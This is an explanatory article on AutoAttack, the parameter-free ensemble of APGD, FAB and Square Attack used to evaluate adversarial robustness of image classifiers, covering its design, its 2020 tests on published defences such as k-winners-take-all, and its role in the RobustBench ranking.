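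The sixth model, an MNIST defence by Taghanaki and colleagues, does not fit this explanation. APGD left it with 23.83% accuracy, while all six versions of PGD left it with between 20.23% and 20.61%, so step size hardly mattered. With the DLR loss, every attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

APGD's advantage was smaller under the ℓ2 limit. Croce and Hein tested six models, and APGD most often gave the lowest robust accuracy, but only by a marginal amount. With cross-entropy, the robust accuracies from all seven attacks were within about 0.2 points of each other on each of the five CIFAR-10 models.

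Neither remedy is enough when the gradient carries little information. One of the 43 models keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps as the image changes. APGD lowered this model's accuracy more than any version of PGD did, but only to about 32% with cross-entropy and 31% with DLR. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, lowered it to about 20%.

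## Four attacks combined into AutoAttack (2019–2020)

APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with DLR fail on different models, but both follow the gradient of a loss, so a model with uninformative gradients can make both fail. Croce and Hein therefore added two attacks that work differently, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) and Square Attack. They had published both in 2019, Square Attack with colleagues. FAB searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the model misclassify it. Square Attack changes the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a misclassification. These four attacks make up AutoAttack.

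### FAB: the shortest way across the boundary

PGD and APGD search for any adversarial example within ε of the original image. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, which instead searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. An image counts as robust at a given ε if the smallest perturbation found is larger than ε, so one run of FAB gives a model's robust accuracy at every ε. AutoAttack only checks whether that perturbation is within the chosen ε.

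The decision boundary between the correct class y and a wrong class l consists of the images where the two logits are equal. In a neural network this surface is usually curved. FAB approximates it with a flat one, using the logits and their gradients at the current image xₜ:

$$z_l(x_t)-z_y(x_t)+\big\langle\nabla_x z_l(x_t)-\nabla_x z_y(x_t),\;x-x_t\big\rangle=0$$

The distance from the current image to this plane is

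$$d_l=\frac{|z_l(x_t)-z_y(x_t)|}{\|\nabla_x z_l(x_t)-\nabla_x z_y(x_t)\|_q},$$

with q = 1 for an ℓ∞ attack and q = 2 for an ℓ2 attack. FAB computes this distance for every wrong class and heads for the nearest plane.

The class with the nearest decision boundary need not be the one with the second-highest score. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the correct class leads class A by 2 and class B by 1. Raising the first pixel by one brightness step cuts the lead over A by 0.3, and raising the second cuts it by 0.1. Each change cuts the lead over B by only 0.05. The boundary with A is then 2/(0.3 + 0.1) = 5 steps away in the ℓ∞ norm, and the boundary with B is 1/(0.05 + 0.05) = 10 steps away, so FAB moves the image toward the boundary with A.

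It then projects the image onto the chosen plane by finding the nearest point on the plane that is also a legal image. DeepFool, an earlier attack that FAB builds on, ignores the legal range and clips the result afterwards. If the first pixel in the example is already at 253, it can rise by only 2. DeepFool would raise both pixels by 5 and clip the first, which closes only 1.1 of the gap of 2. FAB would raise the first pixel by 2 and the second by 14, which closes the whole gap. If the plane contains no legal image, FAB moves to the corner of the legal range closest to the plane.

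Repeated projections alone would find the boundary, but not necessarily a point on it close to the original image. FAB therefore projects the original image x onto the same plane and mixes the two results. If a is the projection of the current image and b the projection of the original, the basic step is

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,b,\qquad \alpha=\min\left\{\frac{\|a-x_t\|}{\|a-x_t\|+\|b-x\|},\;0.1\right\}$$

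The weight on b is small because the flat approximation is reliable only near the current image. FAB also makes both projection moves 5% longer than necessary, which helps it cross the real boundary.

When the new image is misclassified, FAB records it if it is the closest adversarial example so far. It then takes a backward step, moving a tenth of the way back to the original, and continues from there.

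In a simple ℓ2 example, the original image is at (0, 0) and the boundary is a straight vertical line 5 units to its right. Earlier steps have brought the attack to (4, 3). The projections are a = (5, 3) and b = (5, 0), and α is 0.1. With the extra 5%, the new point is (5.07, 2.7), just across the boundary and 5.74 from the original. The backward step leads to (4.56, 2.43). The next round crosses the boundary again at about (5.04, 2.23), which is 5.51 from the original. Further rounds bring the distance closer to 5, the smallest possible.

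After its last iteration, FAB makes three quick attempts to shorten the best perturbation. Each attempt estimates where the decision boundary lies on the line between the original image and the adversarial example.

FAB has no step size, and rescaling the logits does not affect it. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the distance formula by 100, so the planes do not move. Croce and Hein showed the advantage on a CIFAR-10 network trained with a replacement for the usual loss. The network's accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy was 90.2% at both step sizes they tried. When they divided the logits by a million, PGD reduced the accuracy to 12.9% with one step size and 2.5% with the other. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without any rescaling.

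But FAB still needs the direction of the gradient. It caused no new errors in the model that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, so accuracy stayed at 79.28%.

### Why FAB needs a targeted form

The standard form of FAB computes the gradient of every logit at every iteration to find the nearest plane. With 224 × 224 colour images and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, these gradients contain about 150 million numbers, or 600 megabytes in single precision, for each image in the batch.

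The targeted form fixes one wrong class t in advance and uses only the plane between t and the correct class. It needs only the gradient of z_t − z_y, however many classes there are. The target only sets the direction of the search, and any misclassification counts as a success. With nine targets, the attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

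Targeting also made the attacks stronger on most models. Croce and Hein compared untargeted attacks with five restarts to targeted attacks with nine classes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Targeting gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models for APGD with DLR and on 29 of 32 for FAB. The largest difference was on the model trained with sensible adversarial learning, whose robust accuracy was 48.41% under untargeted APGD and 35.93% under targeted APGD. The targeted attacks used more iterations (900 compared with 500), but this alone probably does not explain a gap of more than 12 points. Targeting nine classes also prevents an attack from spending all its restarts on the same wrong class, as an untargeted attack can.

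On MNIST, the untargeted forms usually did better, but Croce and Hein chose the targeted forms because Square Attack was stronger than both forms on that dataset.

### Square Attack: random search with coloured squares

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) assumes a black-box attacker who can query the model for its scores. The attack uses random search, a method dating from 1963 that proposes a random change and keeps it only if it improves the result. It minimizes the correct class's score minus the highest score of any wrong class, which is the CW loss with its sign reversed.

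The ℓ∞ attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it randomly shifts each of the three colour channels up or down by the full ε. At ε = 0.05 on an undefended VGG-16 network, the median successful attack took one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successfully attacked images.

At each iteration, the attack chooses a square at a random position and a random sign for each colour channel. It adds 2ε or −2ε to every value of that channel inside the square, then clips the result to the allowed range. If a pixel value was 100 in the original image and ε is 8, it ends at either 92 or 108, whatever its value just before the step. The attack then queries the model once for the new image's scores. It keeps the change if the correct class's lead has shrunk and otherwise restores the previous image. The search ends when the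 model misclassifies the image or the attack has used all its queries.

The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule, much as APGD's steps do. The share of the image that a square covers halves at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. AutoAttack starts at 80% and keeps this schedule, which Andriushchenko and colleagues designed for 10,000 queries, although it stops at 5,000. The last two halvings therefore never happen. For a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image, the published schedule gives these sizes:

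| From iteration | Share of the image | Side of the square in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 29 |
| 10 | 40% | 20 |
| 50 | 20% | 14 |
| 200 | 10% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 7 |
| 2,000 | 2.5% | 5 |
| 4,000 | 1.25% | 4 |

Square changes are well suited to attacking convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small square filters over the image. A filter responds most strongly when the change covers its whole window, and a square contains more of these windows than any other shape with the same number of pixels. With 36 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete windows, a 3 × 12 rectangle contains 10 and a 2 × 18 rectangle contains none.

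Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on an undefended ResNet-50. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and giving each colour channel a single sign within the square reduced it to 73. With rectangles instead of squares, the average was 93.

The ℓ2 version limits the perturbation's total length, so a larger change in one part of the image leaves less for the rest. At each iteration, the attack therefore erases the perturbation in one square window and uses the freed length to increase it in another.

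### Why random search works when gradients fail

Square Attack only compares the loss at two images, so it doesn't matter whether the loss surface between them is flat, jagged or stepped. Each proposal also changes pixel values by up to 2ε, which can move the search past small bumps that would trap a gradient attack. Rescaling the logits has no effect, because multiplying both losses by the same positive number doesn't change which is smaller.

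The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks masks its gradients under ℓ2 attacks. At an ℓ2 limit of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts left it with 36.0% robust accuracy, while a single run of Square Attack left 2.4%. Square Attack also reduced the robust accuracy of an MNIST model trained with logit squeezing to 2.6% in a single run of up to 20,000 queries. PGD with 10,000 restarts had reduced it to 5.0%.

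Square Attack doesn't use gradients, which makes it weaker when a model's gradients are informative. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it left 53.10% robust accuracy, almost nine points more than targeted APGD. Its main use in AutoAttack is to find adversarial examples when a model's gradients mislead the other three attacks.

### The standard pipeline

AutoAttack first discards the images that the model misclassifies without any attack, then runs the four attacks in a fixed order. After each attack, only the images that the model still classifies correctly go on to the next. Croce and Hein's documentation for the code gives the following settings for the standard ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tests; each white-box run has 100 iterations.

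| Order | Attack | Runs per image | Total budget per image | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD, cross-entropy, untargeted | 1 | 100 iterations | about 200 |
| 2 | APGD, DLR, targeted | 9 | 900 iterations | about 1,800 |
| 3 | FAB, targeted | 9 | 900 iterations | about 2,700 |
| 4 | Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

The last column counts forward passes, which compute the scores, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. APGD needs one of each per iteration, while FAB needs an extra forward pass for its backward step. An image on which all four attacks fail requires about 9,700 passes in total, more than half of them for Square Attack.

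A robust model takes longer to test because more images reach the slower later stages. In *Less is more?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues counted an average of 6,683 passes per image for one robust CIFAR-10 network, only 196 of them from the first attack. They and others have since asked which parts of AutoAttack a tester could drop.

Descriptions of these settings vary, partly because the settings changed. The first version of AutoAttack used untargeted attacks with five restarts each. Croce and Hein switched to the targeted forms of FAB and APGD with DLR in August 2020, but the introduction of their final paper still mentions five restarts. Melis and colleagues report ten target classes, which is impossible on CIFAR-10 because each image has only nine wrong classes. They also describe Square Attack's ℓ∞ starting point as uniform noise, but the Square Attack paper specifies stripes.

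Other implementations can differ too. FAB runs for 10 steps by default in Torchattacks but 100 in AutoAttack, so a weak result with the Torchattacks default may be due to the small number of steps rather than the attack itself. A tester who reports an AutoAttack score should use the standard version of the original code or list every change.

### The worst case over four attacks

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly, and each attack, run alone on all ten, breaks five of them:

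| Attack | Images it breaks when run alone | Robust accuracy from this attack alone | New images it breaks in the pipeline | Robust accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 50% | 6 | 40% |
| FAB, targeted | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 | 50% | 7 | 30% |
| Square Attack | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 50% | 8 | 20% |

Only images 9 and 10 survive all four attacks, so the combined robust accuracy is 20%, although no single attack gets below 50%.

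The number of new images an attack breaks depends on its place in the order. Square Attack adds only image 8 here because it comes last, but if it went first, it would break five images. The final score would still be 20%, since the order does not affect which images at least one attack can break (apart from small differences due to random starting points). To compare the attacks, a tester has to run each one on all the images, which the code offers as a separate option.

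Real attacks overlap much more than in this example. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, targeted APGD alone left 44.28% robust accuracy, and all four attacks together left 44.04%. Combining them helped more on the first of the two models trained with bilateral adversarial training, where targeted APGD left 33.61%, FAB left 31.19%, and all four together left 29.35%.

Croce and Hein also want the attacks to be diverse in case one fails completely. In their tests, each of the four attacks did much worse than the best of the others on some models, but at least one always worked well. For targeted APGD, the most reliable of the four, the largest gap to the best attack was less than 12 percentage points, compared with 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

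### What "parameter-free" means

AutoAttack is parameter-free in the same sense as APGD, in that its attacks contain constants but the tester does not tune them. For example, FAB always moves a tenth of the way back toward the original image after a success, and Square Attack always starts with squares that cover 80% of the image. The tester supplies only the model, the images, the norm and ε.

The fixed values are not the best for every model. In the original experiments with Square Attack, the first squares covered 5% of the image for undefended ImageNet networks, 30% for the logit-pairing defences and 80% for adversarially trained MNIST networks. In their 2019 tests of FAB, Croce and Hein extended each projection by 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but by 30% on a reduced version of ImageNet.

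Testers also choose how many queries and restarts an attack gets. On the model that keeps only its strongest activations, Square Attack with its usual 5,000 queries reduced robust accuracy to 20.44%. When Croce and Hein gave it 10,000 queries and ten restarts, robust accuracy was 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Tuning can make an attack stronger on a particular model, and a tester who suspects a problem should try it. Fixed settings help two teams that test the same model get nearly the same result.

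### Versions for randomised models

Athalye and colleagues had attacked randomised defences using expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many passes. For example, suppose the average gradient for a pixel is 0.1, and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The gradient from one pass has the right sign about 63% of the time. Averaging 20 passes reduces the standard deviation to 0.067, and the sign is then right about 93% of the time.

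For randomised models, Croce and Hein used untargeted APGD with cross-entropy and with DLR, averaging 20 gradients at each step. They also adapted Square Attack to keep a square only if it reduced the average loss over 20 passes. Each iteration then took 20 times as much computation, so they reduced the number of iterations to 1,000. They left out FAB, which stops so close to the decision boundary that a slight change in the model can undo its success. On one randomised model, FAB left 63.07% robust accuracy, compared with 11.69% for APGD with cross-entropy.

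They then classified each adversarial image five times. When several attacks had produced an adversarial image from the same original, they kept the one the model misclassified most often.

In the released code, the version for randomised models runs only the two forms of APGD, each once with 20 averaged gradients, and omits Square Attack. A model that combines randomness with gradient masking can therefore look more robust under this version than it is. The user must select this version, because the standard one only prints a warning and continues if it detects random outputs.

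Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix* that the code also judges success from a single evaluation of each candidate, ignoring how much the model's output varies. If a model misclassifies a candidate 30% of the time, one misclassification is enough for the code to count the image as broken. The later attacks then skip that image, although one of them might have found a change that fools the model 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore changed how the code selects adversarial examples.

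### The more expensive version

The released code also includes AutoAttack+, which adds untargeted APGD with the DLR loss and untargeted FAB to the standard four attacks. The three untargeted white-box attacks have five restarts each, while the targeted attacks and Square Attack keep their standard settings. These changes raise the maximum number of white-box iterations per image from 1,900 to 3,300.

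The extra attacks are most likely to help on datasets such as MNIST, where the untargeted forms often did better. With many classes, the untargeted form of FAB has the memory problem that the targeted form avoids. Croce and Hein used the standard version, not AutoAttack+, for the results they list with the code.

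## AutoAttack tested on published defences (2020)

A defence's published robust accuracy usually came from attacks that its designers had chosen and tuned themselves. Croce and Hein checked these figures by running AutoAttack on more than 50 models from recent machine-learning and computer-vision papers. Most of the models (49) are deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same image, and the rest are randomised.

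### The models and the overall result

Of the 49 deterministic models, 42 were publicly available and four came from the defences' designers on request. Croce and Hein retrained the other three with the designers' code. Several teams did not reply or could not supply a model, so the sample leaves out defences that only the original team could check.

Each test used the norm and perturbation size from the defence's own paper, and covered the whole test set (1,000 images for ImageNet).

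| Dataset | Norm | ε | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.031 (almost the same as 8/255) | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.02 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 2 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 9 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 3 | 1 |

For 48 of the 49 models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. The median drop was 3.9 points.

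The smallest drops in robust accuracy are weak evidence on their own, because some papers had tested only a subset of the images or a slightly different network. A robust accuracy near 50% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain a difference of one or two points, but not 30.

All 13 large drops were under the ℓ∞ limit. The six ℓ2 models lost between 0.09 and 6.79 points, but all six used some form of adversarial training, so these results give little evidence of how well AutoAttack works against masked gradients under the ℓ2 limit.

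### Where AutoAttack changed little

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a published robust accuracy of 47.04%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 44.04%. This network had become a standard target for new attacks, as had TRADES, a variant of adversarial training from 2019. Public leaderboards recorded the lowest robust accuracy that anyone had reached on each, often with a great deal of computation. AutoAttack, with no tuning, came close to three of these records and beat the fourth:

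| Model | Published | Lowest on the leaderboard | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.03% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 56.43% | 53.07% | 53.08% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.62% | 88.25% | 88.50% |
| TRADES, MNIST | 95.60% | 93.33% | 92.81% |

AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the published figure for every model except one, a CIFAR-10 network that Qin and colleagues had trained to behave almost linearly around each image. Their own attack, which used far more computation, had left 52.81% robust accuracy, while AutoAttack left 52.84%, a difference of three images out of 10,000.

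The change to targeted attacks allowed AutoAttack to find a lower robust accuracy than another published evaluation that used much more computation. Alayrac and colleagues had tested their CIFAR-10 network using a form of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, or about 72,000 passes through the network per image, and reported a robust accuracy of 56.30%. AutoAttack needs at most about 9,700 passes. Its first version, with untargeted attacks, reduced accuracy to 56.92%, while the standard version reduced it to 56.03%.

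For one MNIST model, Croce and Hein also give a certified lower bound on robust accuracy, which limits how much AutoAttack can overestimate it. The original paper had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38% under attack. AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%, and the certified bound is 93.32%, so AutoAttack overstates the true value by at most 0.64 points. However, the designers had trained this model to have a tight certificate, and the result does not show how close AutoAttack comes to the true value on other kinds of defence.

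### Where the ranking changed

The large drops changed which defences ranked highest. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at ε = 8/255, the two with the highest published robust accuracy came 17th and 22nd under AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues' network rose from 17th to 10th, and a model that Carmon and colleagues trained with additional unlabelled images rose from third to first.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
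|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with unlabelled images | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.51% | 57.23% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, first model | 92.80% | 58.6% | 29.35% |
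| Bilateral adversarial training, second model | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Restricting the hidden space | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% |

For the five defences from feature scattering to the second bilateral model, the published robust accuracies are all within 2.5 points of those measured using APGD with cross-entropy and five restarts. The original evaluations had therefore found about as many adversarial examples as a good cross-entropy attack can find. Most of the further drop in accuracy came from FAB and targeted APGD with the DLR loss, which have different objectives.

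The choice of loss mattered most for a CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues. They trained the network to place each image's features close to a fixed centre for its class. Its logits are the negative distances to these centres, so it predicts the class with the nearest centre. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that the highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. In single precision, a gap that large makes the cross-entropy gradient exactly zero.

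The model classified 93.52% of unaltered images correctly, and a single run of APGD with cross-entropy lowered this only to 89.48%. Targeted APGD, whose DLR loss does not depend on the scale of the logits, lowered it to 0%. The published robust accuracy was 31.4%, so replacing the original attack with cross-entropy APGD alone would have overstated the model's robustness by much more.

The robust accuracy of a second version of the model, which added adversarial training, fell only from 55.0% to 43.48%. This is close to the result for Mądry and colleagues' network, which is larger. The training loss had made the standard attack fail against both versions, but only the adversarially trained one was actually robust.

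Other published figures were wrong simply because the original tests were too weak. In 2019, a team also led by Pang trained three networks to make diverse predictions and combined their outputs. The version without adversarial training had a published robust accuracy of 30.4% at ε = 0.02. APGD with cross-entropy alone lowered this to 0.18%, and AutoAttack lowered it to zero. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the original PGD test ran for only ten iterations.

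The largest drop, from 64.25% to zero, was on the MNIST defence by Taghanaki and colleagues. This is one of the three models that Croce and Hein had to retrain, so the two figures may come from versions of the defence that differ in quality.

### The k-winners-take-all defence

The hardest case in the evaluation is the model from *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019). Xiao, Zhong and Zheng designed it to make gradients useless. An ordinary network passes each layer's outputs through a function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Their replacement keeps the k largest outputs of the whole layer and sets the rest to zero. In the model tested with AutoAttack, k was a tenth of the number of outputs in the layer.

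Suppose a layer has four outputs, (4.00, 3.01, 3.00, 0.50), and k is 2. The next layer receives (4.00, 3.01, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third output by 0.02, the next layer receives (4.00, 0, 3.02, 0) instead. That can change which outputs the next layer keeps, and so on through the network, until the logits jump.

Between two jumps in its output, the network is exactly linear and its gradient is correct, but the gradient contains no information about what happens after the next jump. Xiao and colleagues proved that the jumps get closer together as layers get wider. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the correct class's lead over the other classes along a random direction and saw it jump between plateaus, even though the image changed by at most 0.1%.

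Xiao and colleagues tested their adversarially trained model with PGD, MI-FGSM and two other gradient attacks. The strongest attack left 52.4% robust accuracy, compared with 46.3% for the same architecture with ReLU. They also checked for gradient masking, one sign of which is a black-box attack that outperforms white-box attacks. On a smaller version of the model, adversarial examples transferred from an independently trained copy left 67.2% accuracy, while gradient attacks left 50.7%. They concluded that this sign was absent, but transfer was the only kind of black-box attack they tried, and its failure is weak evidence against gradient masking.

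AutoAttack includes a black-box attack that queries the model directly, and it produced a very different result:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy, untargeted with five restarts | 32.38% |
| APGD, DLR, untargeted with five restarts | 31.27% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack | 18.50% |
| Square Attack, 10,000 queries and ten restarts (500 images) | 8.0% |

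FAB failed completely because it estimates where the decision boundary would be if the network's current linear piece continued, but that piece ends long before the estimated point. APGD did better, probably because its large early steps reach many different pieces, and the network happens to misclassify the image on some of them. Tramèr and colleagues also had the impression that PGD found adversarial examples for this kind of model by chance.

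Square Attack, which needs no gradient, lowered accuracy by 58.8 percentage points on its own, compared with 60.8 for all four attacks together. Without it, AutoAttack would have measured a robust accuracy of roughly 30%.

The longer run of Square Attack, with up to 20 times as many queries, reduced the model's robust accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images (with a margin of error of about 2.4 points), so AutoAttack had overstated it by about ten points. Even 8.0% is probably too high, because Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a smaller adversarially trained version to 0.16% with an attack designed for this defence. At every step, their attack averages 20,000 gradients from noisy copies of the image.

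AutoAttack's result was enough to reject the defence. Even 18.50% is far below the 46.3% published for the ReLU version, and ordinary adversarially trained models usually lost only a few points under AutoAttack. The new activation function had apparently made adversarial training less effective. As with thermometer encoding, the likely reason is that the training attack, here PGD with eight iterations, was too weak on such a model.

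### How far each attack fell short

In the tests by Croce and Hein, the attacks had their worst gaps to the best single attack on models with quite different weaknesses:

| Attack | Worst gap | Model with the worst gap | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 89 points | Pang and colleagues, class centres | The gradient rounds to zero |
| Square Attack | 70 points | Chan and colleagues, smoother gradients | Random search is slow when gradients are informative |
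| FAB | 59 points | k-winners-take-all | The linear estimate of the boundary is wrong |
| APGD, targeted DLR | under 12 points | k-winners-take-all | The gradient is valid only very close to the image |

(One table in the paper's appendix lists 88.55% for Square Attack on a model that other attacks reduced to almost zero, which would make its worst gap larger. The first version of the paper gave 21.55% for the same model, so the later figure is probably a misprint.)

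A tester who relied on any single attack other than targeted APGD could have overstated a model's robust accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Combining different attacks protects against this.

The protection is incomplete because three of the four attacks use gradients. When a model spoils its gradients thoroughly, the result depends mainly on one run of Square Attack. On the k-winners-take-all model, that run kept the evaluation from failing completely but did not give an accurate figure.

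Most of the original evaluations were so weak that a single fixed attack could improve on them. The first version of AutoAttack was tested on 33 deterministic models. Untargeted FAB alone gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure on 29 of them, APGD with the DLR loss on 28, and APGD with cross-entropy on 22. Square Attack did so on only 13, but these included all six MNIST models.

### Randomised defences

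Croce and Hein also tested six randomised CIFAR-10 models from three papers. On the first three in the table below, they used the adapted attacks that average over the model's randomness. All six results at ε = 8/255 were below the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ResNets with added noise | 82.39% | 51.48% | 45.56% |
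| ME-Net with adversarial training | 84.9% | 52.8% | 26.3% |
| ME-Net | 87.2% | 40.8% | 18.2% |
| JEM-10 | 90.99% | 47.6% | 9.92% |
| JEM-1 | 92.31% | 41.8% | 8.15% |
| JEM-0 | 92.82% | 19.8% | 6.36% |

ME-Net deletes a random share of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Because this is slow, the ME-Net results cover only 1,000 images. Tramèr and colleagues had designed an attack for ME-Net that reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 32% and that of an ordinary version to 15%. AutoAttack reduced them to 26.3% and 18.2% respectively, so here a general method roughly matched a specialised one.

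JEM is a classifier that also serves as a generative model of images. The number in each version's name is the number of random refinement steps that version applies to an image before classifying it. In the published figures, which Croce and Hein had to estimate from the original paper's results, ten steps raised robust accuracy from 19.8% to 47.6%. Under AutoAttack, the same ten steps raised it only from 6.36% to 9.92%.

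Even this small gain may be overstated. Croce and Hein ran the standard attacks on JEM-0, where randomness has little effect, and reused the resulting adversarial images on JEM-1 and JEM-10. An attack computed directly on JEM-10 might have lowered its accuracy further. At ε = 4/255, the accuracy of the three JEM models fell by 8.2 to 24.6 points.

APGD with cross-entropy was the best single attack on all of the randomised models, although it had the worst gap on the deterministic ones. Square Attack did badly, leaving 78.61% accuracy on the ensemble with added noise, only about four points below the accuracy on unaltered images. Random noise in the loss makes it hard to tell whether a proposed change has helped, and the adapted version ran for only 1,000 iterations. No single attack in the set was therefore consistently good on both kinds of model.

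### A minimum test

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", not as the strongest possible attack, because it had worked reasonably well on every model they tried, needed no tuning and required relatively little computation. As a minimal test, it can show that a defence is weak, since every adversarial example it finds is real, but high accuracy against it only means that the defence deserves further testing.

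The evaluation strongly supports the first part of this proposal. Without any knowledge of how the defences worked, AutoAttack showed that the published robust accuracy of 13 deterministic defences was more than ten percentage points too high. Croce and Hein had chosen between targeted and untargeted attacks after comparing them on many of the same models, so the models were not an entirely independent test of the final version. This matters little for the main result, because the first version had already found lower robust accuracy than published for 32 of 33 deterministic models.

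The evidence that AutoAttack's own figures are accurate is weaker. The certified MNIST model and the leaderboard results suggest that, for models with adversarial or certified training, the figures are close to the true robust accuracy, or at least to the results of the best known attacks. On the k-winners-take-all model, AutoAttack's figure was about ten points off, and Croce and Hein found this only because they ran one of the four attacks for longer.

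Later papers have often been less clear about the difference between a minimum test and a complete one. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a popular response to the checklist of Carlini and colleagues, citing its fixed settings and variety of attacks. But the checklist's main recommendation is an adaptive attack, which a fixed set of attacks cannot provide.

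## AutoAttack as the standard test of a public ranking (2020–2026)

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. It soon also became the measure used in RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers that Croce and colleagues launched in October 2020. The ranking grew out of a table of results kept with AutoAttack's code. According to a September 2021 announcement in the AutoAttack documentation, this table was no longer up to date and readers should consult RobustBench instead.

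Because AutoAttack is fixed and known in advance, designers may, deliberately or not, produce a model that scores well on it without being more robust. RobustBench therefore excludes the kinds of model on which AutoAttack is most likely to fail, and records the results of stronger attacks when someone finds them.

### Tasks and rules

Each RobustBench ranking fixes a dataset, a norm and a perturbation size. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 robust models across the four rankings that use AutoAttack:

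| Dataset | Norm | ε | Robust models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 30 |

Each task uses one perturbation size so that results are comparable, although models can rank differently at other sizes. Separate rankings cover common corruptions such as fog. Because these corruptions involve no attacker, the score is the average accuracy over many types and strengths of corruption.

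A new entry needs a public paper, and its designers must share the trained network so that Croce and colleagues can run AutoAttack on it. Designers may temporarily list their own AutoAttack result without sharing the network, but the result appears as unverified.

The rules exclude models whose gradients are zero for most inputs, such as those with thermometer encoding. Attacks that don't use gradients are usually weaker, and BPDA is hard to standardise because the tester has to choose an approximation to suit each defence. Croce and colleagues knew of no defence relying only on zero gradients that had competitive robustness.

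The ranking excludes randomised models partly because the same image can be classified correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so robust accuracy has no single meaning. Randomness also makes gradients noisy, and averaging them does not always fix this. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) shows what could happen without this rule. It describes networks that mask their gradients but remain partly vulnerable to Square Attack. Combining several of them into a simple randomised ensemble defeated Square Attack too, and the ensembles' estimated AutoAttack accuracy was close to the best known on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

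Finally, the ranking excludes models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, for example to clean the image first. An attacker would have to compute gradients through every step of that optimisation, which takes a great deal of computation or is impractical. Testers usually have to design a combination of losses by hand for each defence.

These rules also exclude some defences that may work. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and help to certify it, and that their restrictions may bias the ranking. They promised to lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests became available, but the project's documentation still listed all three in May 2026.

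### The warning and the best known result

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even when a model satisfies the ranking's rules. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack on the k-winners-take-all network with 30 restarts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

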